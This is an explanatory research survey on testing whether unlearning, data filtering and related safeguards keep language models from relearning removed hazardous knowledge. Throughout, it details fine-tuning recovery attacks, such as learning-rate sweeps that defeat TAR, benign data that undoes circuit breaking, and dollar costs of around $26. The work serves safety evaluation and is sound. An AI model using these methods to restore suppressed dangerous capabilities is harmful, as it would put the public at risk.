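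The bilingual model now appeared from its outputs to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the never-exposed model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result when they removed multiplication and division from a model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction. A randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs learned at about the never-exposed model's pace, so the faster relearning came from the original weights, not the outputs.

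Matching the weights would rule this out, and the guarantee survives in a weaker form when the match is only approximate. One definition that Yoon and colleagues discuss, borrowed from differential privacy, requires the unlearned and retrained models to be statistically close. For any set of possible weights, the probability that one procedure produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus δ. Running an attack and recording whether it worked is just a test applied to the weights, so for any attack and any number of steps N,

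P(unlearned model recovers within N steps) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model recovers within N steps) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, an attack that works on 5% of retrained models works on at most about 5.6% of unlearned ones. The bound also applies to failures, so an attack that fails on only 1% of retrained models fails on at most about 1.2% of unlearned ones. The unlearned model is therefore about as resistant to attack as the retrained model, even if the retrained model has little resistance.

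Unlearned models can relearn more slowly or more quickly than a model that was never exposed to the data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten class, fine-tuning each for 50 updates and counting how often the class reappeared. Every unlearned model produced the forgotten class less often than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more often on photographs of celebrities. Slower relearning is good for safety, but it is still strictly a mismatch with the retrained model, and it may reflect damage to the weights that a different attack could get around.

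### One scrub measured against two baselines

Rosati and colleagues started with Google's public two-layer model, BERT-tiny, and trained it to sort news articles into four classes. They chose World and Business as the classes to remove and kept Sports and Science/Technology. After 400 updates, the model classified 91.7% of the World and Business articles correctly.

The scrub then ran for 1,000 updates. It pushed the model's internal activity on World and Business articles towards its activity on randomly chosen articles from the other two classes, while continuing to train the model on those other two. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to 53.4%, close to the 50% scored by models that had never trained on them. Accuracy on the kept classes was 96.3%.

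To measure recovery, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights and counted updates until the model reached 75% accuracy on the removed classes and a sufficiently low loss. They tried three learning rates and kept the fastest. The table compares the scrubbed model's recovery times with those of two baselines: the original BERT-tiny, which had neither the news training nor the scrub, and a model with random weights, which the researchers stopped training after 1,000 updates.

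The last two rows show one of the three runs before and after the function-preserving rescaling, which changes how strongly training steps affect different weights.

| Scrubbed model | Updates to recover | r against original BERT-tiny (75) | r against random weights (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 252 | 3.4 | below 0.25 |
| Single run, before rescaling | 280 | 3.7 | below 0.28 |
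| Same run, after rescaling | 25 | 0.33 | below 0.025 |

The scrub comfortably passes against the original model and fails against random weights. Variation between runs doesn't put the pass in doubt, since moving both averages one standard deviation in the unfavourable direction still gives 185/80, or about 2.3. The rescaling is a problem for the pass, because an attacker who knows about it recovers the classes in a third of the time that the original model needs.

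If the same rescaling also made the original model eleven times faster, that model would need about 7 updates and the ratio would return to 3.7. The single run shows that the pass depends on the attack family. The researchers didn't report the rescaled attack on the original model, so the run doesn't establish what the ratio would be if both models faced the same attacks.

The original model is also an imperfect control because it had never trained on the kept classes, and it got only 34% on them, against the scrubbed model's 96%. A BERT-tiny trained only on Sports and Science/Technology would be a closer match, but nobody knows whether it would learn the other two classes faster or slower. BERT's original training text may also have included similar news, so the original model is untrained only with respect to this one stage. Sorting news with a two-layer network is also very different from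 virology in a large language model.

In this example, the original BERT-tiny is public, so it is both the model before it acquired the capability and a model the attacker can download. Making the scrub stronger would give no further protection, because an attacker would start from the original instead. After the rescaling, however, the scrubbed model is the better starting point and needs 50 fewer updates than the original.

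### Has the training influence gone, or is the public protected?

Separating these two questions resolves much of the disagreement over baselines. For the first, the right comparison is a model that never saw the material. If the scrubbed model learns the material more easily than that model does, some influence of the original exposure probably remains. When the exposure came late in training, a copy saved before it can serve as the comparison model.

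Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may not behave as people want. It may invent answers because it lacks the relevant evidence, or answer correctly from other sources. They reply that unlearning is only a claim about the influence of particular data, and that anything further is a matter of policy. That is a good defence of their definition, but it also means that meeting the definition doesn't establish safety.

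Shah and colleagues treat the two questions as one when they write that their gold standard would also make suppression a strong defence against malicious fine-tuning. This follows only if creating the capability in the baseline model takes substantial resources. A general model that could learn hazardous virology from a short course of training doesn't meet that condition.

Whether the public is protected depends on an attacker's cheapest route to the capability, so the comparison that matters is with the best model available to download. Random weights are relevant only to someone who can't get a better starting point, which is rare now that capable models are free to download. The cost of training from random weights is mainly useful as an upper limit on how expensive removal can make an attack. In the invented example, the scrubbed model has lost its virology when judged against a model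 never exposed to it, but an attacker can still get a virology model for $500 by starting from the other company's model. Without that model, the price would be $20,000, and a more thorough removal could raise it only until some other starting point became cheaper.

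## Budgets in data

How hard it is to restore a capability depends on what data the attacker has to train the model on. An attacker who has the papers whose content the developer tried to remove may only need to train the model on them again, while one who has only novels may make no progress. A data budget has to include how many examples the attacker has, how similar they are to the removed material, and how hard they are to get.

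For any one source of data, the restoration cost can be written as

R(source) = the fewest distinct examples from that source with which some allowed attack reaches the pass mark

R is infinite if no number of examples is enough. Henderson and colleagues turned this around by fixing the number of examples and comparing scores. In the virology case, an attacker might have:

- the removed material itself, meaning the papers the developer tried to make the model forget;
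- other material from the same field, such as virology articles that don't contain the answers to the test;
- unrelated text, such as novels;
- text written by another model, on any subject.

If a model recovers the capability after training on novels, this shows that it still had the knowledge, but a model trained on papers that contain the answers may have learned them again.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

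Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to fine-tune a model on removed facts and still distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. The developer picks a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another and tries to remove them all. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a random part of the set, and the test covers only the rest. One of their datasets lists the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the attacker trains the model on the first date and it then gives the second correctly, the second date must still have been in its weights.

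Training on one suppressed fact can bring back another. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that this happens because current methods add a single shared inhibitor to the model, so fine-tuning that undoes it for a few facts undoes it for all of them.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Call the answer Y, the original weights θ and the weights after unlearning U(θ). The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

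I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the treated weights would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. This is stricter than any limit on cost. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't extract the answer from such weights and would have to find it elsewhere.

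Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute. They worked mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tried three methods: RMU, a method that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and one that trains it on wrong answers. They kept only treated models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to retain. The attacker then trained on 628 multiple-choice questions, with up to six passes through them, and the test used 157 others. The score was

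recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of facts from pretraining: the years, a set of exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. The original model got the same training, so practice with the question format can't explain the result.

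The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker has restored. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 33%. A rate of 88% would mean 66% accuracy, which is still high enough to show that most of the knowledge has come back.

The fourth dataset, random birth years for made-up people, had a different outcome. The researchers first had to teach the model these birthdays by fine-tuning. As a control, they attacked a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU still had a high recovery rate on this dataset, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, so they may have removed most of the birthdays. An earlier version of the dataset, in which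 a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, had also shown recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

The design can't test skills because it requires items that can't be inferred from one another, and every working program teaches something about how to write others. If training on half of a set of programs restores a model's ability to write the other half, the model might have either recovered the skill or learned it again. This is a serious gap for hazardous virology, where planning and troubleshooting matter as well as facts. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, Roger argues that skills also rest on knowledge, such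 as the syntax of a programming language, which a developer could remove like other facts. That may be right, but it doesn't supply independent test items, so measuring a skill still requires a comparison with a never-exposed model.

One commenter on the post wondered whether the test is too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, and a little Harry Potter text might then be enough to restore the rest. The reply was that if the information is that easy to restore, there is little confidence that nobody could extract it. The definition supports the reply, because if the shape of the hole reveals the missing fact, the weights still carry information about it.

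The test can also be too lenient. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might pass, because training on some facts wouldn't restore the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case by teaching the birthdays to one half of the layers and using the other half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

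### Recovery from none of the forgotten examples

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, gave the attacker even less data. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare their results with a model that had never seen the pictures to be forgotten. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A classifier retrained without those pictures recognised slightly under half of them.

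Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%, around the same as the retrained classifier's. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on only the other 49,500 pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the extra accuracy must have come from traces of the forgotten pictures in the weights.

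The pictures had to be unusual for the same reason that Deeb and Roger's facts had to be independent. A classifier will recognise an ordinary airplane it has never seen, so a correct label doesn't show that it has seen that picture before.

R is zero here when counted in forgotten examples. Its ratio to the learning cost is also zero, because the retrained classifier needs more than zero forgotten examples. For these classifiers, the removal failed even against an attacker with no hazardous data, which a developer might think is the weakest attacker worth considering. A data budget therefore has to cover harmless data as well.

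This attacker had the rest of the developer's training set. Recovery was a bit weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues instead used pictures of the same kind that the classifier had never trained on. Language model developers often keep their training data private, which might hinder this attack slightly, but the result doesn't suggest that secrecy would stop it.

The methods that failed had barely moved the weights, while retraining from scratch produced weights far from the original ones. The researchers therefore tried adding random noise to all the weights, or pushing them away from their old values, while training on the retained pictures to repair the damage. Both approaches resisted the attack much better but lost some accuracy on new pictures. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since some ways of rescaling the weights move them a long way without changing what the model computes,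 and so remove nothing.

### How closely the data must match

Language models are harder to study this way because it is less clear which text is related to which knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to restore hazardous knowledge using only a small amount of general, public information that didn't directly answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and one unlearned model's average rose from 1.27 to 6.2, about the same as before unlearning. The grades reflect how relevant and well-written the answers were, which is not quite the same as correctness.

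They also ran a small experiment on how closely the retraining data must relate to what was unlearned. A model memorized lists of English first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then unlearned them. The researchers trained it further on various texts without that pair and checked whether it would again produce "Mark" after "Anthony". It never did without further training. It always did after training on the lists cut off at "Anthony", but only 20% of the time after training on women's names and 9% after gibberish.

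This suggests that closely related text works best. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this idea, which grades the attacker's data as highly, moderately or barely relevant to the removed knowledge, with meaningless Latin filler at the bottom. More relevant data initially seemed to restore more of the knowledge. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the more relevant datasets were also larger, so the models trained on them had received more updates. When they trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and used the best result during training, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, the filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

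That comparison measured how much the wording overlapped with the original model's answers. Overlap could rise simply because a damaged model starts to write normal sentences again, so it is weaker evidence than a correctly stated fact.

In another experiment, Yoon, Hong and colleagues used a stricter measure. They took a model that had learned about 200 fictional authors, made it forget ten of them, and tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names. Training on questions of the same form about different authors restored the names better than training on other facts about the same ten. With one unlearning method, the similarly worded questions worked within a few steps, while the other facts restored none of the names even after many. Similarity in form can therefore matter more than similarity in subject, although the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb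 and Roger found such facts less reliable for testing.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested relatives of RMU, found that a small number of removed or related examples restored the knowledge fully but irrelevant ones did not, in contrast with the earlier findings that fine-tuning on unrelated data restores RMU-treated models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared mixtures of attack data on the fictional authors and got the most recovery by combining removed and retained material. Either kind alone recovered little, as did paraphrases of the removed text. But each attack made only one pass through its data, so the combined set may have benefited from more updates, as in BLUR.

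The disagreement probably comes from differences in unlearning methods, amounts of training and scoring, and nobody has varied all of these together. Until someone does, a developer can't safely assume that an attacker with only unrelated text is harmless. An evaluation should try several data sources, alone and mixed, with the same number of training steps for each, and report the lowest restoration cost.

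### When scarce data is a real barrier

Scarce data can protect the public only if the model actually lacks the knowledge. If the virology is still in the weights, restricting access to every virology paper may not help, because an attacker might restore the knowledge with other data. To teach it to a model that never had it or has lost it, an attacker needs data that contains it, so the supply of that data matters.

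Attackers can usually obtain data that has been published. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of protein sequences on data without any viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance, for about $80 of computing in the most expensive case. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could get them too.

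Text can be harder to assemble than protein sequences, which already come in a standard format. O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 305 million tokens to restore their filtered language model. If a scientific paper has about 10,000 tokens, an attacker who never repeats one would have to find, download and clean about 30,000 papers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100, but this assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, which they note may not always be true. For a small group without much expertise, collecting the data could be the larger expense. An attacker who needs only one answer, and has the paper that contains it, can skip training and put the paper in the prompt.

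The attacker also does not necessarily need data on the exact thing that is missing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The researchers fine-tuned it on some of the missing viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, the model predicted that species' genome about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. Predicting a sequence falls far short of designing a dangerous one, but the result means that withholding data on one species gives little protection when data on its relatives is public.

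The argument that data is scarce is strongest for data that laboratories have not published or not yet produced. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it could contribute to dangerous capabilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. The highest covers data linking variants of potential pandemic viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. Approved researchers could work with the most sensitive data inside secure facilities but could not take it away. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for malicious fine-tuning would lessen concerns about releasing models openly.

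The proposal assumes that a model can't easily work out how a virus behaves from its genetic sequence alone, because cells and organisms are too complicated. It acknowledges that some existing models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalize from limited kinds of data. Controls also have to come early because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The proposal therefore concentrates on new data.

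Text from other models also reduces scarcity, because an attacker can generate as much of it as they can pay for. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on answers that a safeguarded model was willing to give closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between those models and an unrestricted leading model. Generated text can supply explanations and worked examples that are tedious to collect from the literature, but not the results of unpublished experiments unless the other model can work them out. The explanations and examples are likely to improve as models do. A developer who relies on a shortage of suitable text should therefore expect that protection to weaken after release, even if no new virology is published.

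## Budgets in training steps, compute and money

An attacker who has suitable text still has to train the model on it. Researchers usually measure this training in steps, sometimes in tokens or arithmetic operations, and rarely in money. Converting between these units is simple, but each leaves something out.

### From steps to dollars

In one training step, the model processes a batch of text and the algorithm adjusts the weights once. The conversions are:

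tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = operations / (operations per second on one GPU × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

An operation here is a floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. The 6 is a rule of thumb that counts about two operations per weight to predict a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

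The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* makes a good example. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.86 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, using batches of 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Multiplying these gives 328 million tokens, but they report 305 million, so either they rounded the number of steps or some sequences were shorter. The attack went through its collection of papers twice, so only about half of those tokens were distinct. With the reported total,

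6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10^19 operations

If a GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, both assumed but plausible figures for a modern data-center chip, the attack takes 8.7 GPU-hours and costs about $26. This is consistent with Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of under $100.

The rule of thumb can underestimate compute. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in their own pretraining, mainly because they saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. With the same overhead, the attack would cost about $36.

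### What each unit leaves out

The number of tokens per training step varies widely between papers. A full batch in the *Deep Ignorance* attack above held 32,768 tokens, while Rathi and Radford pretrained with ten times as many per step. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues used batches of six exam questions in attacks of up to 510 steps. If a question and its answer options take about 100 tokens, the longest of those attacks used roughly 300,000 tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* attack ran for about 20 times as many steps but used about 1,000 times as many tokens.

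A count of training steps leaves out the time and memory each step takes, which an attack can increase. Rosati and colleagues built a defence that works by slowing training down, and found that an attacker could undo it by making the model larger. In their most demanding test on a small model, this raised the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds and the memory from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes.

Token counts are easier to compare than step counts, but they don't reflect the size of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without the articles on biology and related sciences. It took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, or about six minutes on the assumed GPU, to bring the model's biology up to the level of one trained on all of English Wikipedia. The same number of tokens would take more than two and a half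 hours on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

A count of operations reflects model size but not how efficiently the hardware runs. O'Brien and colleagues put the GPU work of building and running their most compute-intensive filter at 2.62 × 10^20 operations, less than 1% of what it took to train the model. At the assumed speed, that is about 180 GPU-hours, but their filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The count leaves out work done on ordinary processors, such as the keyword search, and the GPUs probably ran far below full speed. An attacker with poorly tuned software would also pay for more GPU time than the operation count implies.

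Money is the closest measure of what an attacker has to budget for, but the computing bill for one successful run is only part of the total. The attacker may have had to try several settings and discard failed runs. Someone also has to set up the software, prepare the data and notice when training is going wrong. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run many more. At the assumed prices, 100 steps of their attack cost 26 cents and 10,000 cost $26, both small amounts compared with the cost of a week of a skilled person's time.

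By one estimate, collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate is based partly on WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure is a loose guide, because some of the money paid for exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need, but actually dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a fairly harmless substitute.

### One safeguard, several step counts

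The number of steps needed to restore a capability depends heavily on the learning rate (how much each step adjusts the model). Rosati and colleagues tested this on published models with various safeguards. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and kept 255 others for testing. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, or after 510 steps.

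The table shows the average number of steps over three runs. TAR is a safeguard that developers build by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. Here it protects an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the last row shows a Llama model of the same size with no safeguard. The filtered model is the *Deep Ignorance* model with the strongest filter.

| Learning rate | 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−6 | 8 × 10^−6 | 10^−5 | 3 × 10^−5 |
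|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Not reached in 510 (30.7% accuracy) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered *Deep Ignorance* model | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not reached in 510 (47.6% accuracy) | 126 |
| Llama without a safeguard | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR held for all 510 steps, and accuracy barely rose from 29%. At ten times that rate, it failed after 66 steps. A developer who had tried only the lowest rate could truthfully report that the model withstood more than 500 steps of fine-tuning. But an attacker who can choose the rate needs at most 66 steps to restore the capability.

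The filtered model also resisted training for 510 steps at one learning rate but failed after 126 steps at three times that rate. The table has no results for it at lower rates. Even the unfiltered version doesn't learn effectively at those rates, so a failure to teach the filtered model wouldn't show whether the filter had any effect.

Finding the right learning rate takes extra training steps. Running the TAR attack at all five rates takes 844 steps, about 13 times as many as the best run alone, but an attacker who starts with the highest rate and stops at the first success needs only 66. The range worth searching is also narrow, because rates above 3 × 10^−5 made training unstable and runs at rates below 10^−6 never reached the pass mark in time. With batches this small, even the full search takes the assumed GPU about a minute of arithmetic.

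TAR raised the number of training steps an attacker needed to reach 60% from 10 to 66, with each model at its best learning rate. These counts include some training in how to take the exam, since even the Llama model without a safeguard started at 48.2% and needed training to reach 60%.

The choice of training data also matters. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10^−5. Rosati and colleagues got one of the same models past their 60% pass mark in 126 steps by training it on exam questions. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two groups used different tests. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public version of the exam, so the attack probably taught some exam technique along with biology. A step count means little without the data, batch size, learning rates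 and pass mark, because it depends on these as well as on the filtered model.

### How much of the range 10,000 steps covers

O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks used more steps and more distinct examples than any of the earlier studies they compared. Next to the cost of training the model in the first place, though, the attacks were tiny. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives a total of 550 billion training tokens, made up of 500 billion from the web and 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The largest attack therefore used

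305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

or about one part in 1,800. The share of compute is the same if the attack updates all the weights, because the number of parameters cancels out. At the assumed prices, pretraining would cost about $47,000 and the attack $26.

Suppose a developer wanted to show that restoring the capability takes as much training as starting from random weights. An attack that stops at 0.055% of that amount leaves more than 99.9% of the range untested. If the model resists the attack, we learn that this attack needs more than 305 million tokens, but it might need 400 million or 400 billion. The test therefore shows only that the ratio r is above 0.00055 for the attacks tried. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very much fine-tuning in absolute terms.

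The whole training cost may also be the wrong denominator. Like any comparison with random weights, it includes the cost of training general skills that the released model already has, so a safeguard could be as good as anyone can reasonably expect and still score close to 0.

One alternative is to divide the number of tokens used in the attack by the number the filter removed. The strong filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from the final one. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and the attack used about 0.65% as many. This denominator is probably still too large, because the keyword filter was deliberately overbroad and much of what it removed was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models with some of the most relevant-looking text they had filtered out, and it restored less of the capability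 than the same number of tokens from scientific papers. An attacker can choose concentrated material and skip most of what the filter removed.

A never-exposed model is not a useful baseline for a filtered model, because the filtered model is itself that baseline, or as close to it as the filter allows. The ratio r is therefore about 1, however small the attack budget. The useful measure for a filtered model is the absolute budget needed to catch up. If an attack ends before the model catches up, its budget is only a lower limit on what that attack would need.

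The ratio is more informative for other methods. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of their Wikipedia model on biology until each predicted biology text as well as the model trained on all the data. The version trained with only the biology articles removed needed 85 million tokens. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million, a ratio of about 0.15 to the filtered model. Their own method, which confines biology knowledge to a small set of weights and then deletes them, needed 92 million, a ratio of about 1.08. The models are small and the test measures text prediction rather than a dangerous skill, but the researchers continued each attack until performance was restored and used a sensible baseline.

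### How Rathi and Radford get a 7,000-fold slowdown

Much larger numbers come from effective compute, which expresses a model's performance as the amount of training that would normally produce it. Rathi and Radford use it to measure how much medicine their filtered models failed to learn. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on about the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. Record each one's loss (prediction error) on medical research articles.
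2. Plot loss against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and join the points. The result is close to a straight line.
3. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f and record its medical loss.
4. Read off the line the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.

The slowdown is then

slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 30 when whole medical documents were removed and more than 7,000 when individual medical tokens were replaced with a placeholder.

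The exact figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to rest on extending the line past the data. When developers choose the best amount of text for each model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model in the series used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in the series.

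Small errors also matter because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is invented for illustration, a medical loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's would correspond to a roughly 7,000-fold slowdown. With an exponent of −0.06, the slowdown would be about 1,600-fold. There is good evidence that token filtering left the model very far behind, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact multiple.

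Effective compute is also useful for measuring side effects. Shilov and colleagues estimate that their method slows the learning of general knowledge by 6%. For a developer deciding whether to use the method, that figure is more informative than a small difference in loss.

### Being behind is different from the cost of catching up

Effective compute measures how far behind a model is at release. Closing that gap may take an attacker much less compute if the model has already learned the language and the biology.

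Rathi and Radford tested relearning separately. They fine-tuned the models on medical articles until each matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text, using the learning rate that took the fewest steps. For comparison, they treated another model with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with whole documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the one with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

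Measured by effective compute, the token-filtered model was more than 230 times further behind at release than the document-filtered one (7,000 against 30), but it needed only about nine times as many tokens to catch up (13 / 1.5). Filtering individual tokens made the capability harder to restore, but by far less than one might expect from the difference in effective compute.

The measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Before the attack, the RMU model's medical loss was about three times that of the token-filtered model, so by effective compute it would have been the furthest behind. Yet it took the least training to restore, and its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. High loss at release can come from a lasting lack of knowledge or from a disruption that a little training repairs, and only an attack can show which.

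The two measures diverge further as models grow. The slowdown from filtering increased with model size, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective. But an attacker needed a smaller share of pretraining compute to catch up by fine-tuning, both for the filtered models and for RMU. A developer who reported only the slowdown would miss this decline and see the safeguard as improving with scale.

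Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and cheaply train the missing material back in for trusted users, while an adversary would still find it quite expensive to do the same. Both would have to teach the model roughly the same things, but the developer already has the data, machines and staff. Whether the cost is a barrier therefore depends on how many of these resources the adversary also has.

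## Access to the weights, and the attackers the definitions leave out

An attacker can use data and computing power to restore a capability only if they can train the model. Someone who has the weights can run as many training steps as they can pay for, unseen, while someone who can only send questions to a company's website can't run any.

### What each level of access allows

An attacker who can only send the model questions can reword requests, add worked examples or reference text, and try prompts designed to get around a refusal, but can't change the weights. The developer sees the whole exchange and, according to Shah and colleagues, can look for misuse in the question, the model's draft reply, the user's past conversations, other users' behavior and background checks. It can then end the conversation or switch the user to a weaker model.

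Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service: the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model that the customer can query through the usual interface. An attacker could use this to restore a suppressed capability. However, the developer sees the training data and all later queries, and the restored copy never leaves its machines. Inspecting the data is a limited safeguard. Shah and colleagues warn that risky training sets may be much harder to spot than risky queries, and that even harmless-looking ones can remove safeguards. A developer could also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data, or have its staff test the data first.

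An attacker with the full weights can also change the model's architecture, its training objective and the way it generates text, all without the developer seeing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, points out that the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. An attacker who steals the weights can do everything that someone with published weights can, but the developer of a stolen model may have chosen its safeguards on the assumption that nobody outside would ever hold the weights.

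Split deployment is one arrangement in between, which Casper and colleagues discuss as a possible step towards full release. Users run part of the model themselves while the developer keeps some layers on its own servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, but researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows as the developer withholds more.

### Why the same removal can be adequate or worthless

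O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the weights that redirect the model's internal activity on hazardous text. When they only asked the models questions, circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering, doing slightly better on multiple-choice biology questions and slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer separately. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

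A developer who keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning could reasonably choose either method. Once the weights are public, circuit breaking alone offers almost no protection, since an attacker can undo it without hazardous text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes unlearning as able to make models substantially safer but so far hard to make robust against harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models.

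This is also why Shah and colleagues value partial suppression mainly for closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppression forces an attacker to run 20 fine-tuning jobs instead of one, and that the developer catches 10% of malicious jobs. The attacker's chance of escaping notice falls from 90% to

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

An attacker with the weights would run the 20 jobs on a rented machine for about $520, or $26 each, which is roughly the computing cost of the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The calculation favors the developer because it treats each job as a separate chance of being caught, whereas an attacker who finds data that gets past the checks once may be able to reuse it.

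### Leaving out those who could train from scratch

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, like Rosati and colleagues' *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. It suggests dealing with them through policies that control access to computing power.

Excluding attackers who can afford to pretrain their own model is reasonable for the largest models but less realistic for small ones. Pretraining one of the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $47,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, which a small company could afford. Those models are weak, and a more useful one would cost more, but the exclusion still needs checking for each model.

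The exclusion also confuses a method of attack with the people who could afford it. Leaving out the method is fair, because the developer can't prevent someone from ignoring its model and building another. But a government laboratory that could spend $10 million on a new model would still prefer to restore the published one for $26. Leaving out the laboratory means ignoring the attacker with the best staff and the most data.

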